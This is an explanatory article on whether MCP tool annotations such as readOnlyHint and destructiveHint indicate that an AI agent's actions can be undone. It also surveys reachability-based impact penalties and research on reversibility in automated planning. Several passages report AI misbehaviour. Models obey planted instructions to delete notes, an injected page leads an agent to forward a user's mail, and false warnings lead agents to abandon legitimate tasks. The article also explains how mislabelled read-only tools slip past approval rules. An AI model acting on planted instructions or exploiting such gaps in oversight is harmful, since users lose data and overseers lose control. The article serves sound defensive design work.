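# Declared tool annotations as evidence of whether an AI agent's actions can be undone

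## The four hints and what it means for an action to be reversible

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by taking actions as well as writing text. It acts through tools, which are functions in other software that read or change something outside the model. Some of those changes are easy to undo and others are permanent, so it helps to know which before calling a tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024, lets a tool's provider attach four true-or-false labels describing how the tool behaves. The agent's software receives these labels before the first call, so it could use them as a quick first guess at whether the agent can undo an action. Engineers and researchers disagree about how good that guess is.

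One example is a small office file server with four tools: `read_file` returns the contents of a file, `create_file` writes a new file but fails if the name is already in use, `delete_file` removes a file, and `send_report` emails a file to an address. In MCP's vocabulary, the server is the program that offers and describes these tools, and the host is the application in which the person works, such as a chat program or coding assistant. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), a study of how people approve destructive tool calls, explains that the host runs the model and forwards its calls. MCP documents often use "client" to mean the host.

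The exchange is short. The host asks the server for its tools, and the server returns a definition of each one. The model picks a tool and fills in the arguments, the host forwards the call, and the server carries it out and sends back a result. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification's page on this exchange, recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, and many hosts therefore stop some calls with an approval prompt. The definition of `delete_file` might look like this:

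```json
{
  "name": "delete_file",
  "description": "Remove one file from the office folder",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "required": ["path"],
    "properties": {
      "path": { "type": "string", "description": "File to remove" }
    }
  },
  "annotations": {
    "openWorldHint": false,
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": true,
    "idempotentHint": true
  }
}
```

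In MCP, the last block is called "tool annotations", and each of its four labels is a hint. (A fifth annotation, `title`, is only a display name.) *Add documentation for tool annotations*, a change to MCP's own documentation, gives the same values for a tool of the same name. The four values describe the tool as a whole, so they are the same for every deletion, whichever file the model names.

### What each hint means

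The definitions below follow Model Context Protocol's *v2026_07_28*, a code listing generated from the protocol's schema.

| Hint | If true | If false | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | The tool may modify it | false |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes | The tool's changes only add | true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | Repeating it may have a further effect | false |
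| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with outside entities, as a web search does | The tool works in a closed domain, as a memory store does | true |

The schema defines "destructive" only by its opposite, in that a tool with the value false "performs only additive updates". `create_file` qualifies because it does not overwrite existing files. An editing or renaming tool does more than add, so its author should leave the value at true. False is the stronger claim, because it is a commitment about every call the tool will ever receive, while true means only that some call may destroy something.

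An action is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect on the environment. A second request to delete the same file returns an error but leaves the folder unchanged, so `delete_file` is idempotent. `send_report` is not, because a second call sends a second email. Sources sometimes apply the term differently. IBM's *Tool Annotations*, a guide to the company's ContextForge software, sets the hint to false for a sample file-deletion tool. The schema's wording favours MCP's own example, since it concerns effects on the environment and an error message is not one. The hint is mainly useful for deciding whether to retry after a failure, but even there its value is limited. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026), a paper on faults between agents and their tools, points out that the hint comes without an idempotency key, the token a service uses to recognise a repeated request.

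Whether a tool counts as "open world" is a matter of judgement. *MCP Tool Annotations* (Nuri, 2025) applies the label to tools that reach a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that run software together. Nuri admits that others would decide differently. OpenAI's guidance for plugin authors, for example, does not count a private workspace as open merely because another company hosts it.

`destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` have meaning only when `readOnlyHint` is false, because a tool that changes nothing cannot be destructive, and repeating it makes no difference. A host can therefore ignore both for `read_file`. Some developers set them anyway. For example, the Kubernetes server that Nuri works on has a tool that only lists installed software, and its definition includes `destructiveHint: false` to make the intent explicit.

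All four hints are optional, and each has a default that applies when it is missing. If the office server's author writes no labels, a host that follows the specification must assume that every tool may modify its environment, may destroy something, is unsafe to repeat and may reach the outside world. In a March 2026 post on its official blog, Model Context Protocol described these defaults as deliberately cautious. According to its documentation for the C# toolkit, clients should assume that `destructiveHint` is true when it has no value.

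Once a host fills in these cautious defaults, an unlabelled `read_file` looks as dangerous as an unlabelled `delete_file`, and the host can no longer tell whether the author chose a warning or left the hint unset. Even a value the host receives may not reflect anyone's decision. The official Go toolkit, as Nuri notes, always transmits `readOnlyHint` and `idempotentHint`, so a tool whose author never considered repeated calls still reaches the host with an explicit `idempotentHint: false`.

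### Whose hints a host may use

The protocol does not check a tool's annotations against its code. A careless or malicious author can put `readOnlyHint: true` on a tool that deletes files, and the host will receive it like any other annotation. Under the specification's current *Tools* page, clients "MUST consider tool annotations to be untrusted unless they come from trusted servers". The schema adds that clients should never make decisions about tool use based on annotations from untrusted servers. MCP's 2025 documentation was stricter. It advised against basing security-critical decisions on annotations alone and made no exception for trusted servers.

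The protocol's designers adopted the rule as a compromise after arguing over whether a host can do anything useful with a flag it cannot trust. The rule lets each host decide which servers to trust and how much weight to give their hints.

The hints entered MCP with the revision dated 2025-03-26, and the latest revision, 2026-07-28, did not change them. The latest revision removed sessions from the protocol and changed how servers request further input, but Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to tool annotations. The definitions and defaults are also the same as in the schema that Model Context Protocol (2025) issued with the preceding revision. Contributors have proposed several new annotations since then, but Nuri, updating the guide in October 2026, found that the project had accepted none of them.

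### Reversible, compensable, irreversible

An action is reversible if the agent can restore the earlier state using actions available to it. On the office server, `create_file` is reversible because `delete_file` removes the file it created. A technician might be able to recover a deleted file from last night's backup, but if the agent can't restore backups or ask the technician to do it, the deletion is not reversible for the agent. What counts as restoring the earlier state is also open to interpretation. If the agent deletes a file and then writes it again with the same contents, most people would consider it restored, but an auditor might not, because the creation date has changed.

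Many actions don't meet this standard but still do no lasting harm. An action is compensable if the agent cannot exactly undo it but can bring the result to an acceptable state with a bounded amount of effort or money. A refund is the usual example. The customer gets the money back, but some days later, and the bank statement shows two transactions. If `send_report` sends a report with a wrong total, sending a corrected one later is also compensation. The idea is familiar from work on database transactions. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* lists as a separate kind of failure the case where software tries to compensate for an operation by assuming it has a true inverse when it has none.

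An action is irreversible when it can be neither undone nor compensated for. If `send_report` delivers confidential medical records to a stranger, no later email can take them back. The same tool can therefore produce a compensable result in one call and an irreversible one in another. Instead of these three categories, formal work on reversibility uses a matter of degree called reachability, which is how surely and how quickly the agent can get from one state to another by the best available sequence of actions.

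A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before examining the evidence in a particular case. Suppose an office's staff managed to restore 70 of the last 100 files they deleted by mistake. Before looking into the next such file, they could reasonably put the chance of restoring it at about 0.7. They would raise that estimate if they learned that the file was in a folder with automatic backups, and lower it if they learned that the backups had stopped in March. Using a hint as a prior means basing the starting estimate on the label. Someone who sees that a tool has `destructiveHint: true` would use that to estimate the probability that the agent can undo a call to it, before looking at the call's arguments or the backups.

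One use for such a figure is an impact penalty, which a designer applies when an agent changes its environment more than its task requires. A penalty that ignored reversibility would be as large for creating a draft the agent can delete as for deleting the only copy of a contract, so the designer needs some estimate of what the agent can undo. Estimating this from the environment's states requires a model of everything the agent could do afterwards, which hardly anyone has for a real office network, whereas the label is already there and easy to read.

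### What "destructive" leaves out

None of the four hints describes whether an action can be undone. `readOnlyHint: true` comes closest, since a call leaves nothing to restore if the label is accurate. For tools that do change something, `destructiveHint` separates changes that may remove or overwrite from changes that only add. `idempotentHint` is about repeating the same call, not making another call that cancels it, and `openWorldHint` is about where the tool reaches. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* reaches the same conclusion from an engineering perspective, noting that the vocabulary has no hint for compensation or for staging, in which a system prepares a change before committing to it.

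On the office server, `destructiveHint` does not always match whether the agent can undo an action. `send_report` adds a message to somebody's inbox and removes nothing, so its author can honestly give it `destructiveHint: false`, but the agent cannot recall the message. `delete_file` is correctly marked `destructiveHint: true`, but an agent that read the file first can write the contents back with `create_file`.

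Real servers show the same gap. *Filesystem MCP Server* (LLLeoLi) republishes the documentation of MCP's reference file server, including a table of each tool's labels. The `move_file` tool has `destructiveHint: true`, with the explanation that it deletes the source file. But the tool fails if the destination already exists, so it overwrites nothing, and a second move in the opposite direction will normally put the file back. The `create_directory` tool has `destructiveHint: false`, yet the agent cannot delete a directory it has created, because the server has no deletion tool. (A comparison on Glama, a directory of MCP servers, confirmed this in November 2026.) Both labels are defensible under the schema's definition, which concerns whether a tool adds or removes things, not whether its actions can be undone.

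Several guides nevertheless explain `destructiveHint` in terms of irreversibility. IBM describes it as a warning that a tool may cause "irreversible changes". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states without qualification that a tool with the hint set to true "performs irreversible actions". Dokploy's *tool annotations*, the documentation for a software deployment platform, also describes such tools as modifying or deleting resources irreversibly. But it includes stopping a running service among their characteristics, and an operator can ordinarily restart a stopped service.

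The schema's definition does not support reading a `destructiveHint` of true as "irreversible", though the mistake is understandable because deletion is the first example that comes to mind and is often final. A host that makes this mistake will ask for approval more often than it needs to, which wastes people's time. Inferring that false means the agent can undo the action is dangerous, because the host would then let `send_report` run without asking for approval.

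## The dispute over using hints that cannot be verified

According to Dumbris (2026), Basil Hosmer of Anthropic wrote the proposal that brought the hints into MCP. Model Context Protocol (2025) listed tool annotations, which only describe tools, among the four major changes in the 2025-03-26 revision. Another was an authorization framework, which controls who may use a server.

Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, questioned the second mechanism while reviewing the proposal. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026), the March 2026 post on the project's blog, reprints the exchange. Spahr-Summers thought the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". Hosmer, who wrote the hints, went further and argued that clients should ignore all annotations from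 untrusted servers, even the display name in `title` and especially those that describe how a tool operates.

The compromise made every annotation a hint that clients distrust by default, though a client with good reason to trust a server may give its hints more weight. This gave Hosmer most of what he had asked for. Model Context Protocol's *Variable ToolAnnotationsSchema* reproduces the schema's rule about untrusted servers, which covers even `title`. The wording does not stop a host from showing such labels to a person.

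### The case for ignoring them

A label is useful to a host only if it can change what the host does. A host could skip the approval prompt for a tool marked `readOnlyHint: true`, but that makes sense only if it trusts the label. Suppose an unknown server offers a tool called `list_old_files`, marked read-only. A developer of a harmless tool would write that label, but so would someone who wanted the tool to delete files unnoticed, since a false label is just as easy to write. The label is therefore very weak evidence that the tool is harmless. Hungerford and colleagues concede that a read-only label from an untrusted server "isn't actionable".

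More labels would not help, because an author willing to lie about `readOnlyHint` would also lie about `trustedHint`, one of the annotations contributors have proposed. Checking the server's identity helps only a little. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026), a proposal for vetting servers before a host uses them, points out that a valid security certificate proves only that the host reached the address it was looking for, which an attacker can own. The host also gets the list of tools from the server, and once it admits the server, it typically exposes every tool on the list to the model, including any the server adds later.

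Guarantees about what a tool can do have to come from something other than its annotations. A tool that runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment, with no network access cannot send files out, whatever its author put in `openWorldHint`, and the hint won't stop a tool that does have access. Hungerford and colleagues agree that such guarantees should come from sandboxes and network controls. They add that even an accurate label cannot make a model resist malicious instructions in the text it reads. One tool's label also cannot describe a risk that comes from several tools together. An email search is harmless alone, but an agent that can also read web pages and send messages might follow an instruction hidden in a page and forward the user's mail to a stranger.

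These arguments are convincing for dishonest servers, but *When Neither Side Confirms* considers a different danger. It assumes that the server and host are both honest and that the model makes the mistake, either because it misread the task or because it obeyed a planted instruction. In the study's experiments, four of five low-cost models carried out a planted instruction to delete a note in 479 of 960 runs. An accurate `destructiveHint` gives a host a reason to stop such a call and ask for confirmation. A sandbox is less help, because an agent whose job is to delete old notes needs permission to delete notes, and the sandbox has no information about which ones the user meant.

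Ignoring the hints also causes problems, because a host that assumes the worst has to ask the user about every call. In *MCP Annotations Being Ignored*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, users reported that ChatGPT had started asking for approval each time it called their tools, even though they had set `readOnlyHint` to true. One called it "really tedious" to keep allowing harmless queries. A few forum posts are weak evidence of how common the problem is. Frequent requests for approval are also a safety concern. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) warn that excessive notifications lead to habituation, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

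### The maintainers' case for using them

Hungerford and colleagues defend the hints by distinguishing between sources. A company that runs its own MCP servers behind a login knows who wrote the labels and can base its policy on them. Someone who installs a server found on the internet should treat its labels as "informational at best". Doshi and colleagues make much the same distinction. They think a company can probably trust the labels on its in-house tools, while an open market would need more, such as a list of approved vendors or certification of the labels. They also want to make labels compulsory and have software outside the agent enforce rules based on them, because a host cannot rely on labels that authors may omit.

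Graduated trust answers Spahr-Summers's question, since a client can use the flag when it knows enough about the server. But it depends on hosts distinguishing between servers, and Hungerford and colleagues acknowledge that most clients still treat installation as the sign of trust. They describe graduated trust as more of a "design opportunity" than a widely available feature. It also protects better against deliberate mislabeling than against carelessness. A company may be right to trust its developers not to mislabel a tool on purpose, yet still have a tool whose label has been wrong since someone added an overwrite option.

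Hosts most often use the hints to decide when to show an approval prompt. If a user asks an agent to clear out old files and the agent picks `delete_file`, the host can list the files and wait for an answer. It can let a trusted server's read-only tools run without a prompt. People can then focus on the calls that matter, provided the read-only labels are correct.

Hosts can also feed the hints into a policy engine, which is software that checks each call against a set of rules. The rules might forbid destructive tools without approval, or block open-world tools once the agent has read private data. The maintainers argue in the post on Model Context Protocol's blog that hints need not be perfectly trustworthy for this purpose if the engine checks them against other signals. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran, 2026) describes a similar system. It vets tools before admitting them, and the facts it passes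 to its rules include mismatches between the behavior a tool's provider declared and the behavior observed.

Cross-checking labels against other signals is the maintainers' best reply to the charge that unverified labels are useless, although much of the evidence then comes from those other signals. If the engine has recorded a tool deleting a file, it no longer needs the label to establish that the tool can delete. The label is still useful before anyone has observed the tool, when it may be the only information about the tool's behaviour apart from its name and description. It is also useful afterwards, because a mismatch, such as a "read-only" tool that turns out to write files, is good reason to doubt the labels on the server's other tools.

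Not every policy includes such a check. Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* gives administrators a rule that blocks calls to any tool that isn't read-only. The platform enforces the rule, so a model cannot override it. But if the rule takes a tool's read-only status from its annotation, a tool that writes data but is labeled read-only will still get through.

### Hints, contracts and the five questions

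The maintainers' post also proposes a test for new annotations. By March 2026 contributors had filed five separate proposals, and Hungerford and colleagues suggested asking the same questions of each:

1. What would a client do differently? Jonathan Hefner, another maintainer, had raised this about an early draft of one proposal. The existing hints all pass. `idempotentHint: true`, for example, lets a client retry after a failure.
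2. Does the annotation need trust to be useful? A false `title` means a bad display name at worst, whereas a false `readOnlyHint` can lead a host to skip a prompt it should have shown.
3. Could `_meta` handle it instead? This is an existing field for custom data. It suits an organisation that runs both server and client, but other companies' clients won't recognise the organisation's private keys.
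4. Does it help a client reason about combinations of tools? `openWorldHint` does to some extent, because a client can use it to notice that a session mixes private data with outside communication.
5. Is it a hint or a contract?

The last question depends on the difference between a hint, which informs a decision, and a contract, which enforces one. On the office server from the previous section, `readOnlyHint: true` on `read_file` is a hint. A contract would be something like running the tool under an account without write permission, so that the operating system refuses any change regardless of the label. The maintainers say that if an annotation is valuable only when it is true, its proposer is really asking for a contract, which belongs in the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime environment.

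Taken literally, this would rule out `readOnlyHint`, since skipping a prompt is a good idea only if the tool is read-only, as the second question implies. The distinction makes more sense when applied to many calls. A host that skips prompts for tools that a trusted server labels read-only saves its user time on nearly every call, and can tolerate an occasional wrong label if backups limit the damage. The hint is then useful despite some errors, which is when the maintainers say hints work best. If a single error would be unacceptable, as with a company's only copy of its accounts, the host needs a contract rather than a hint.

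Under the maintainers' distinction, a prior counts as a hint. An estimate that the agent can undo 70% of a certain kind of call is still useful if the next call turns out to be permanent, as long as the figure is about right over many calls. The distinction therefore allows using a label as a first estimate of reversibility, but not as proof.

Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, which set up an interest group on annotations in April 2026, still lists as an open question how they should interact with trust and human oversight. The charter's questions are tentative, and the group can only make recommendations.

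### Labels that raise caution and labels that lower it

Both sides tend to discuss trust as though it mattered equally for every label. But the cost of believing a false label depends on whether it makes the host more careful or less. Suppose a host has no idea who wrote a server's labels:

| Label | If it is accurate | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| `destructiveHint: true` | The host asks about a call that may destroy something | The host asks unnecessarily |
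| `readOnlyHint: true` | The host skips an unnecessary prompt | The host lets a change through without asking |

A false warning delays the user by a few seconds, while a false reassurance can lead to the loss of the user's files. Someone who wants a tool to delete files unnoticed also has a reason to mark it read-only, but none to mark it destructive. A host can therefore act on a warning from any source, but should act on a reassurance only if it trusts the source. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which classifies agent actions by reversibility, follows the same principle for reassurances by keeping an unclassified tool in the most severe class unless its annotations come from a trusted source.

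This rule makes little difference to a host that follows MCP's defaults. Such a host already treats an unlabelled tool as if every warning applied, so an explicit warning changes nothing. Only the values that differ from the defaults (`readOnlyHint: true`, `destructiveHint: false`, `idempotentHint: true` and `openWorldHint: false`) could change its behaviour. Each of them is a reason to be less careful, so relying on them requires trusting the server. Hungerford and colleagues advise server authors to use three of these reassuring values, setting `readOnlyHint` to true on read-only tools, `destructiveHint` to false on additive ones and `openWorldHint` to false on closed-domain ones.

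Warnings matter to a host that normally runs unlabelled tools without asking, as many do, because `destructiveHint: true` can cause it to prompt the user first. They could also matter to a host with more than one level of caution, such as one that shows an ordinary prompt for unlabelled tools and a more prominent one for tools whose authors explicitly call them destructive.

False warnings can do harm even when each one is only a minor nuisance. A malicious server could mark all its tools destructive so that users get used to clicking "allow" before it makes a harmful call. Warnings can also stop useful work when the agent itself decides whether to proceed. Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, planted false warnings in material that agents read, not in tool labels, and found that they led agents to abandon legitimate tasks. This happened more often when the agents' instructions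 told them to put caution first.

*When Neither Side Confirms* reports that, when a sample of destructive tools was paired with 25 applications under default settings, 60.7% of the pairs had no enforced human approval. That share would fall to 5.4% if every application asked the user before running any tool not labelled read-only or non-destructive. But users would also be prompted more often about tools that an automated search had wrongly flagged as destructive, in 82.6% of pairs instead of 32.5%.

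In the remaining 5.4% of cases, a reassuring label would let a destructive tool run without approval. Some of those labels may have been applied in good faith, as one on `send_report` would be, because the study counts sending a message as destructive.

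## The view that reversibility must be computed from states

Someone who annotates a tool honestly and carefully may still be unable to say whether an agent can undo a call to it. For `delete_file`, the answer depends on what was in the folder before the call and what the agent can do afterwards, and the person who labelled the tool months earlier knew neither. An agent that read the file before deleting it can write it back, but otherwise it needs access to a copy. In controlled experiments with files, Git repositories, databases and browsers, *Can You Undo It?* found that recovery depended on the state saved beforehand and on later changes.

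Some researchers therefore treat reversibility as a property of an action and a state together, so it has to be worked out case by case. Their methods come mainly from reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards by trial and error, and automated planning, where programs search for sequences of actions that reach a goal. Reinforcement learning researchers wanted to discourage agents from doing needless damage, and planning researchers wanted to know which actions could leave a program stuck.

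### Reachability

At the AI company DeepMind, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, defined the reachability of a state $y$ from a state $x$ as

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

A state is a full description of the environment at one moment. The policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action in every state, and $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps an agent following that rule takes to get from $x$ to $y$. If the agent never arrives, the term counts as zero. The discount $\gamma$ is above 0 and at most 1, and values below 1 make slow routes count for less than quick ones. $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over chance, because the same action can have different results, and $\max$ means that the agent uses the best possible policy.

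$R(x;y)$ measures how reversible an action is when $x$ is the state after the action and $y$ is the state before it. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, a state the agent is certain to reach in one step has a reachability of 0.9, and a state it is certain to reach in two steps has 0.81. If the only way back is a restore command that works half the time and otherwise loses the file, the reachability is 0.45. With $\gamma$ at 1, the number of steps doesn't matter, and $R(x;y)$ is the highest probability with which the agent can ever reach $y$.

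### From reachability to a penalty

An impact penalty could be one minus the reachability of the earlier state. Krakovna and colleagues tested this and found that it does not account for how much damage the agent does. Once the agent can no longer return to the earlier state, the penalty is at its maximum, whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred. In one of their test environments, a small grid, the agent had to push a box aside to reach its goal. Pushing it in either direction made the exact starting position unreachable, so the agent took the shorter route and pushed the box permanently into a corner.

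Their alternative, relative reachability, looks at every state the agent might want to reach, including the ones it has never visited:

$$d(s_t;s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\bigl(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\bigr)$$

Here $s_t$ is the agent's state at time $t$, and $s'_t$ is the baseline, the state the environment would be in if the agent had done nothing. $S$ is the set of all states, and $|S|$ is its size. For each state $s$, the formula takes the reachability of $s$ from the baseline and subtracts its reachability from $s_t$. The $\max$ keeps losses and sets gains to zero, and dividing by $|S|$ gives the average. With this penalty, the agent took the longer route and left the box where it could still be moved.

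The designer multiplies the result by a chosen weight and subtracts the product from the agent's reward. This discourages irreversible actions without forbidding them. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. The reward for the omelette should outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the few seconds saved by walking through a vase should not outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

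### One file and three states

Suppose the office server had a trash folder. A file is then present, in the trash or gone. The agent can trash a file that is present, restore one from the trash, or purge one from the trash, after which nothing brings it back. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the reachability of each state from each of the others is:

| From | To present | To in the trash | To gone |
|---|---|---|---|
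| Present | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| In the trash | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Gone | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When the agent trashes the file, the baseline is "present", because that is the state the file would be in if the agent had done nothing. Between the top two rows, the reachability of "present" drops from 1 to 0.9. The other two states become easier to reach, so they add nothing to the penalty. The penalty is 0.1 divided by 3, or about 0.03.

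When the agent purges the file, the baseline is "in the trash". The reachability of "present" drops from 0.9 to 0 and that of "in the trash" from 1 to 0, so the penalty is 1.9 divided by 3, about 0.63. If $\gamma$ is 1, every figure in the top two rows becomes 1 and the bottom row stays the same. The penalty is then 0 for trashing and 2/3 for purging. A $\gamma$ of 1 therefore penalises only what the agent cannot undo, and a lower value adds a small penalty for the effort of undoing other actions.

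This assumes that nothing happens while the agent waits, but many trash folders empty themselves. Krakovna and colleagues account for such delayed effects by comparing two futures in which the agent does nothing more, one starting from its current state and the other from the baseline. Suppose a server setting is changed so that the trash empties after one idle step, and each later step in these futures counts for 0.9 of the one before. The penalty for the same act of trashing then rises from 0 to 0.6, even with $\gamma$ at 1.

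The figures also depend on how the designer describes the states. If the description had left out the trash, with only "present" and "gone" as states, the penalty for purging would be 1/2 instead of 2/3. With two files there are nine states, and the penalty for purging both in one call is 8/9, much less than twice the penalty for purging one. The formula gives every state equal weight, although an office would care far more about some files than others. Krakovna and colleagues suggest adding weights, which the system might learn from human feedback.

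Attainable utility, a related measure that Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed, replaces the states in the sum with a set of goals. It compares how well the agent could achieve each goal from its current state and from the baseline, then averages the differences. It normally counts gains as well as losses, so it would penalize the agent for acquiring an administrator's password as well as for destroying a file.

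### What "doing nothing" means

The choice of baseline mattered as much as the formula. One option is to compare the current state with the task's starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tried this with relative reachability in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Eating the dish is irreversible, so the agent took it off the belt. An office agent with the same baseline would have a reason to restore a draft that a colleague had just deleted on purpose.

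Another option is to compare with a world in which the agent never acted. In a test of this baseline, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. With a discount below 1, it collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted.

The worked example above uses the baseline that avoided both problems, which replaces only the agent's latest action with doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate a weakness of this baseline with an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent does nothing, the car crashes, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of this research, extends the worry to any task that does harm if it stops halfway. Moving a company's records from one database to another would be such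 a task.

All these experiments used tiny grid worlds. The exact method needs the reachability of every state from every other, and Krakovna and colleagues say calculating this is impractical for anything more complex. A system of twenty files, each with three possible states, has about 3.5 billion states overall. The researchers propose using a sample of representative states instead, but leave that to future work.

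### Reversibility in automated planning

Planning researchers usually ask a yes-or-no question, which is whether any sequence of actions leads back to the earlier state. Many of them use a notation called STRIPS, in which a state is the set of facts that are true in it. An action has three lists, which give the facts it needs, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. The trash folder looks like this:

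| Action | Needs | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trash | present | in the trash | present |
| Restore | in the trash | present | in the trash |
| Purge | in the trash | (nothing) | in the trash |

If the facts an action needs are all true, the program removes the facts in the last column from the state and adds those in the third. After a purge, no fact about the file is left, so none of the three actions is possible and the agent can't undo the purge. STRIPS relies on somebody's declarations, as MCP does, but a STRIPS author declares what each action does, and the program works out from this whether the agent can undo it.

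Undoing an action often takes more than a single opposite action. *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning*, by Daum, Torralba and colleagues, gives the example of a flight that uses up fuel. To undo it, the plane must refuel, fly back and refuel again. In another of the paper's test problems, the program has to undo switching off a satellite's instrument. Switching the instrument back on wipes its calibration, so the program must also turn the satellite towards a calibration target and recalibrate. The right steps depend on where the satellite was pointing.

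Daum and colleagues also define a weaker property, rectifiability, for cases where an exact return is impossible or unnecessary. An action is rectifiable if the agent can get back to a state in which everything that was true before is true again, perhaps with some extra facts. This definition suits cases where a file is restored and the only difference is an extra line in a log. But it treats every extra fact as harmless, so under it `send_report` needs no correction, because the tool only adds a message to an inbox. `destructiveHint: false` also doesn't distinguish harmless additions from harmful ones.

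An action is uniformly reversible if one fixed sequence of actions undoes it in every state under consideration. On the office server, deleting the same path undoes `create_file` whatever else is in the folder. Undoing `delete_file` means writing back the old contents, which differ from file to file, so no single sequence works for every file. A hint that is the same for every call could exactly describe only uniform reversibility.

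Chrpa, Faber and Morak (2021), in *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility*, proved that one sequence of steps can undo an action in every state where the action is possible only if no step involves anything that the action's preconditions don't mention. If a step does, that thing will have a different value in some state, and there the sequence will either fail or end in the wrong state.

One example is a truck that drives from A to B on one-way roads and can return through C. If the roads are the only constraint, the return route always works. If each place has room for only one truck, the route works only when C is free, but the description of driving from A to B does not include C. The drive is then uniformly reversible only among the states in which C is free.

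### How hard the question is

*On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2020) shows that checking reversibility is at least as hard as planning itself. The proof turns any planning problem into a question about reversibility by adding two actions. The first leads from an artificial state to the problem's starting point, and the second leads from the goal back to the artificial state. The agent can undo the first action only if it can get from the starting point to the goal, so determining whether that action is reversible also determines whether the problem has a solution.

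Later work covers harder versions of the problem. *Non-deterministic Action Reversibility* (Med, Morak and colleagues, 2025) covers actions with uncertain outcomes. *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning*, which Morak, Chrpa and colleagues presented in July 2026, covers actions with parameters. Actions with parameters are the closest match to a tool, since `delete_file` stands for a separate action for every possible path.

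| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Can the agent undo the action in every state considered? | PSPACE-complete |
| Does one sequence undo it in every state where it is possible? | PSPACE-complete |
| With uncertain outcomes, might the agent get back? | PSPACE-complete |
| With uncertain outcomes, can it be sure of getting back? | EXPTIME-complete |
| Can it undo an action with parameters, for a fixed set of objects? | EXPSPACE-complete |
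| The same, for any objects and any logical condition on the states | Undecidable |

PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and every known method can take exponentially long on some cases. EXPTIME-complete problems are known to require exponential time in the worst case, and EXPSPACE-complete problems exponential memory. No program can solve an undecidable problem correctly in every case. The problem in the second row becomes easier if the sequence has to be fairly short. The theorem about the truck also helps, because it lets the program ignore everything that the action's own description leaves out.

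These results apply to the worst case, and ordinary cases can be much easier. Daum and colleagues tested their method on standard planning problems, in which an action left an average of 174 relevant facts untouched. Those facts have too many combinations to check one by one, so their program reasons about many states at once. When it found a way to undo an action, it usually did so in under a second. On some problems, though, it could neither find a way to undo the action nor show that none existed.

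### A working example from cloud computing

The approach works especially well in cloud administration. Administrators start and delete virtual machines and disks by sending commands to a provider, and one mistaken command can destroy a disk and all its data. Weber, Wada and colleagues built a system that checks a model of each command's effects and warns the user before an irreversible command runs (*Supporting Undoability in Systems Operations*, 2013).

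The tool can also undo changes. According to CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, it saves a description of the cloud resources at a checkpoint. To go back, it gives a planning program the saved description, the current one and the model of the commands, and the program returns a list of commands that restores the checkpoint. For operations that can't be undone, slides from the research centre NICTA (2013) describe a substitute called "pseudo-do". When a user deletes a disk, the tool records it as deleted but doesn't delete the real disk until the user confirms with a separate "commit" command.

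According to Daum and colleagues, the planner needed only about three seconds to check all 35 commands in the model, which covered part of Amazon's cloud service. Most of the effort went into writing the model, and small omissions produced wrong answers. For example, only a stopped machine can be started, and the first version of the model left out the fact that a stopped machine never has a public address. The checker therefore considered stopped machines that still had an address, which never occur, and wrongly reported that a start command could not be undone. Weber and colleagues suggested that the provider or an administrator add such facts by hand. Daum and colleagues' program can find the necessary ones automatically, but somebody still has to describe the commands first.

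### Learning reversibility from experience

An agent might also learn what it can undo from the order in which observations occur. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) credits this method to Grinsztajn and colleagues, who published it in 2021. If whole vases often come before broken ones and never after them, breaking a vase is probably irreversible. If open doors come before closed ones about as often as after them, closing a door is probably reversible. Research on a learned "arrow of time" uses the same idea.

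This removes the need for a hand-written model, but the learner has data only on what people or agents happen to do. If nobody in the records ever restored a file from the trash, trashing will appear as irreversible as purging. Similarly, the agents in Krakovna and colleagues' experiments initially assumed that no state was reachable from any other and revised this as they observed new transitions. They would have treated trashing as irreversible until they observed a file being restored. This assumption is cautious, like MCP's defaults.

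### What an agent using other people's tools lacks

Naiff and Goel point out that judging an action's impact requires a baseline world to compare with, a measure of the difference, and a model that predicts what the action will do. The measure is a formula that a designer can take from the literature. But an agent that calls a stranger's tools has no baseline, no predictive model, and no description of the state, which the calculation also needs.

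The agent doesn't have the state, because a server returns only what its tools are built to return. The office agent can read files, but it cannot see whether last night's backup ran, how long the server keeps deleted files or who else has the folder open. People have the same difficulty. *Rollback Mechanisms for Cloud Management APIs Using AI Planning* notes that cloud customers have "limited visibility and indirect control", which makes it hard for even those who know the service well to return a system to an earlier state.

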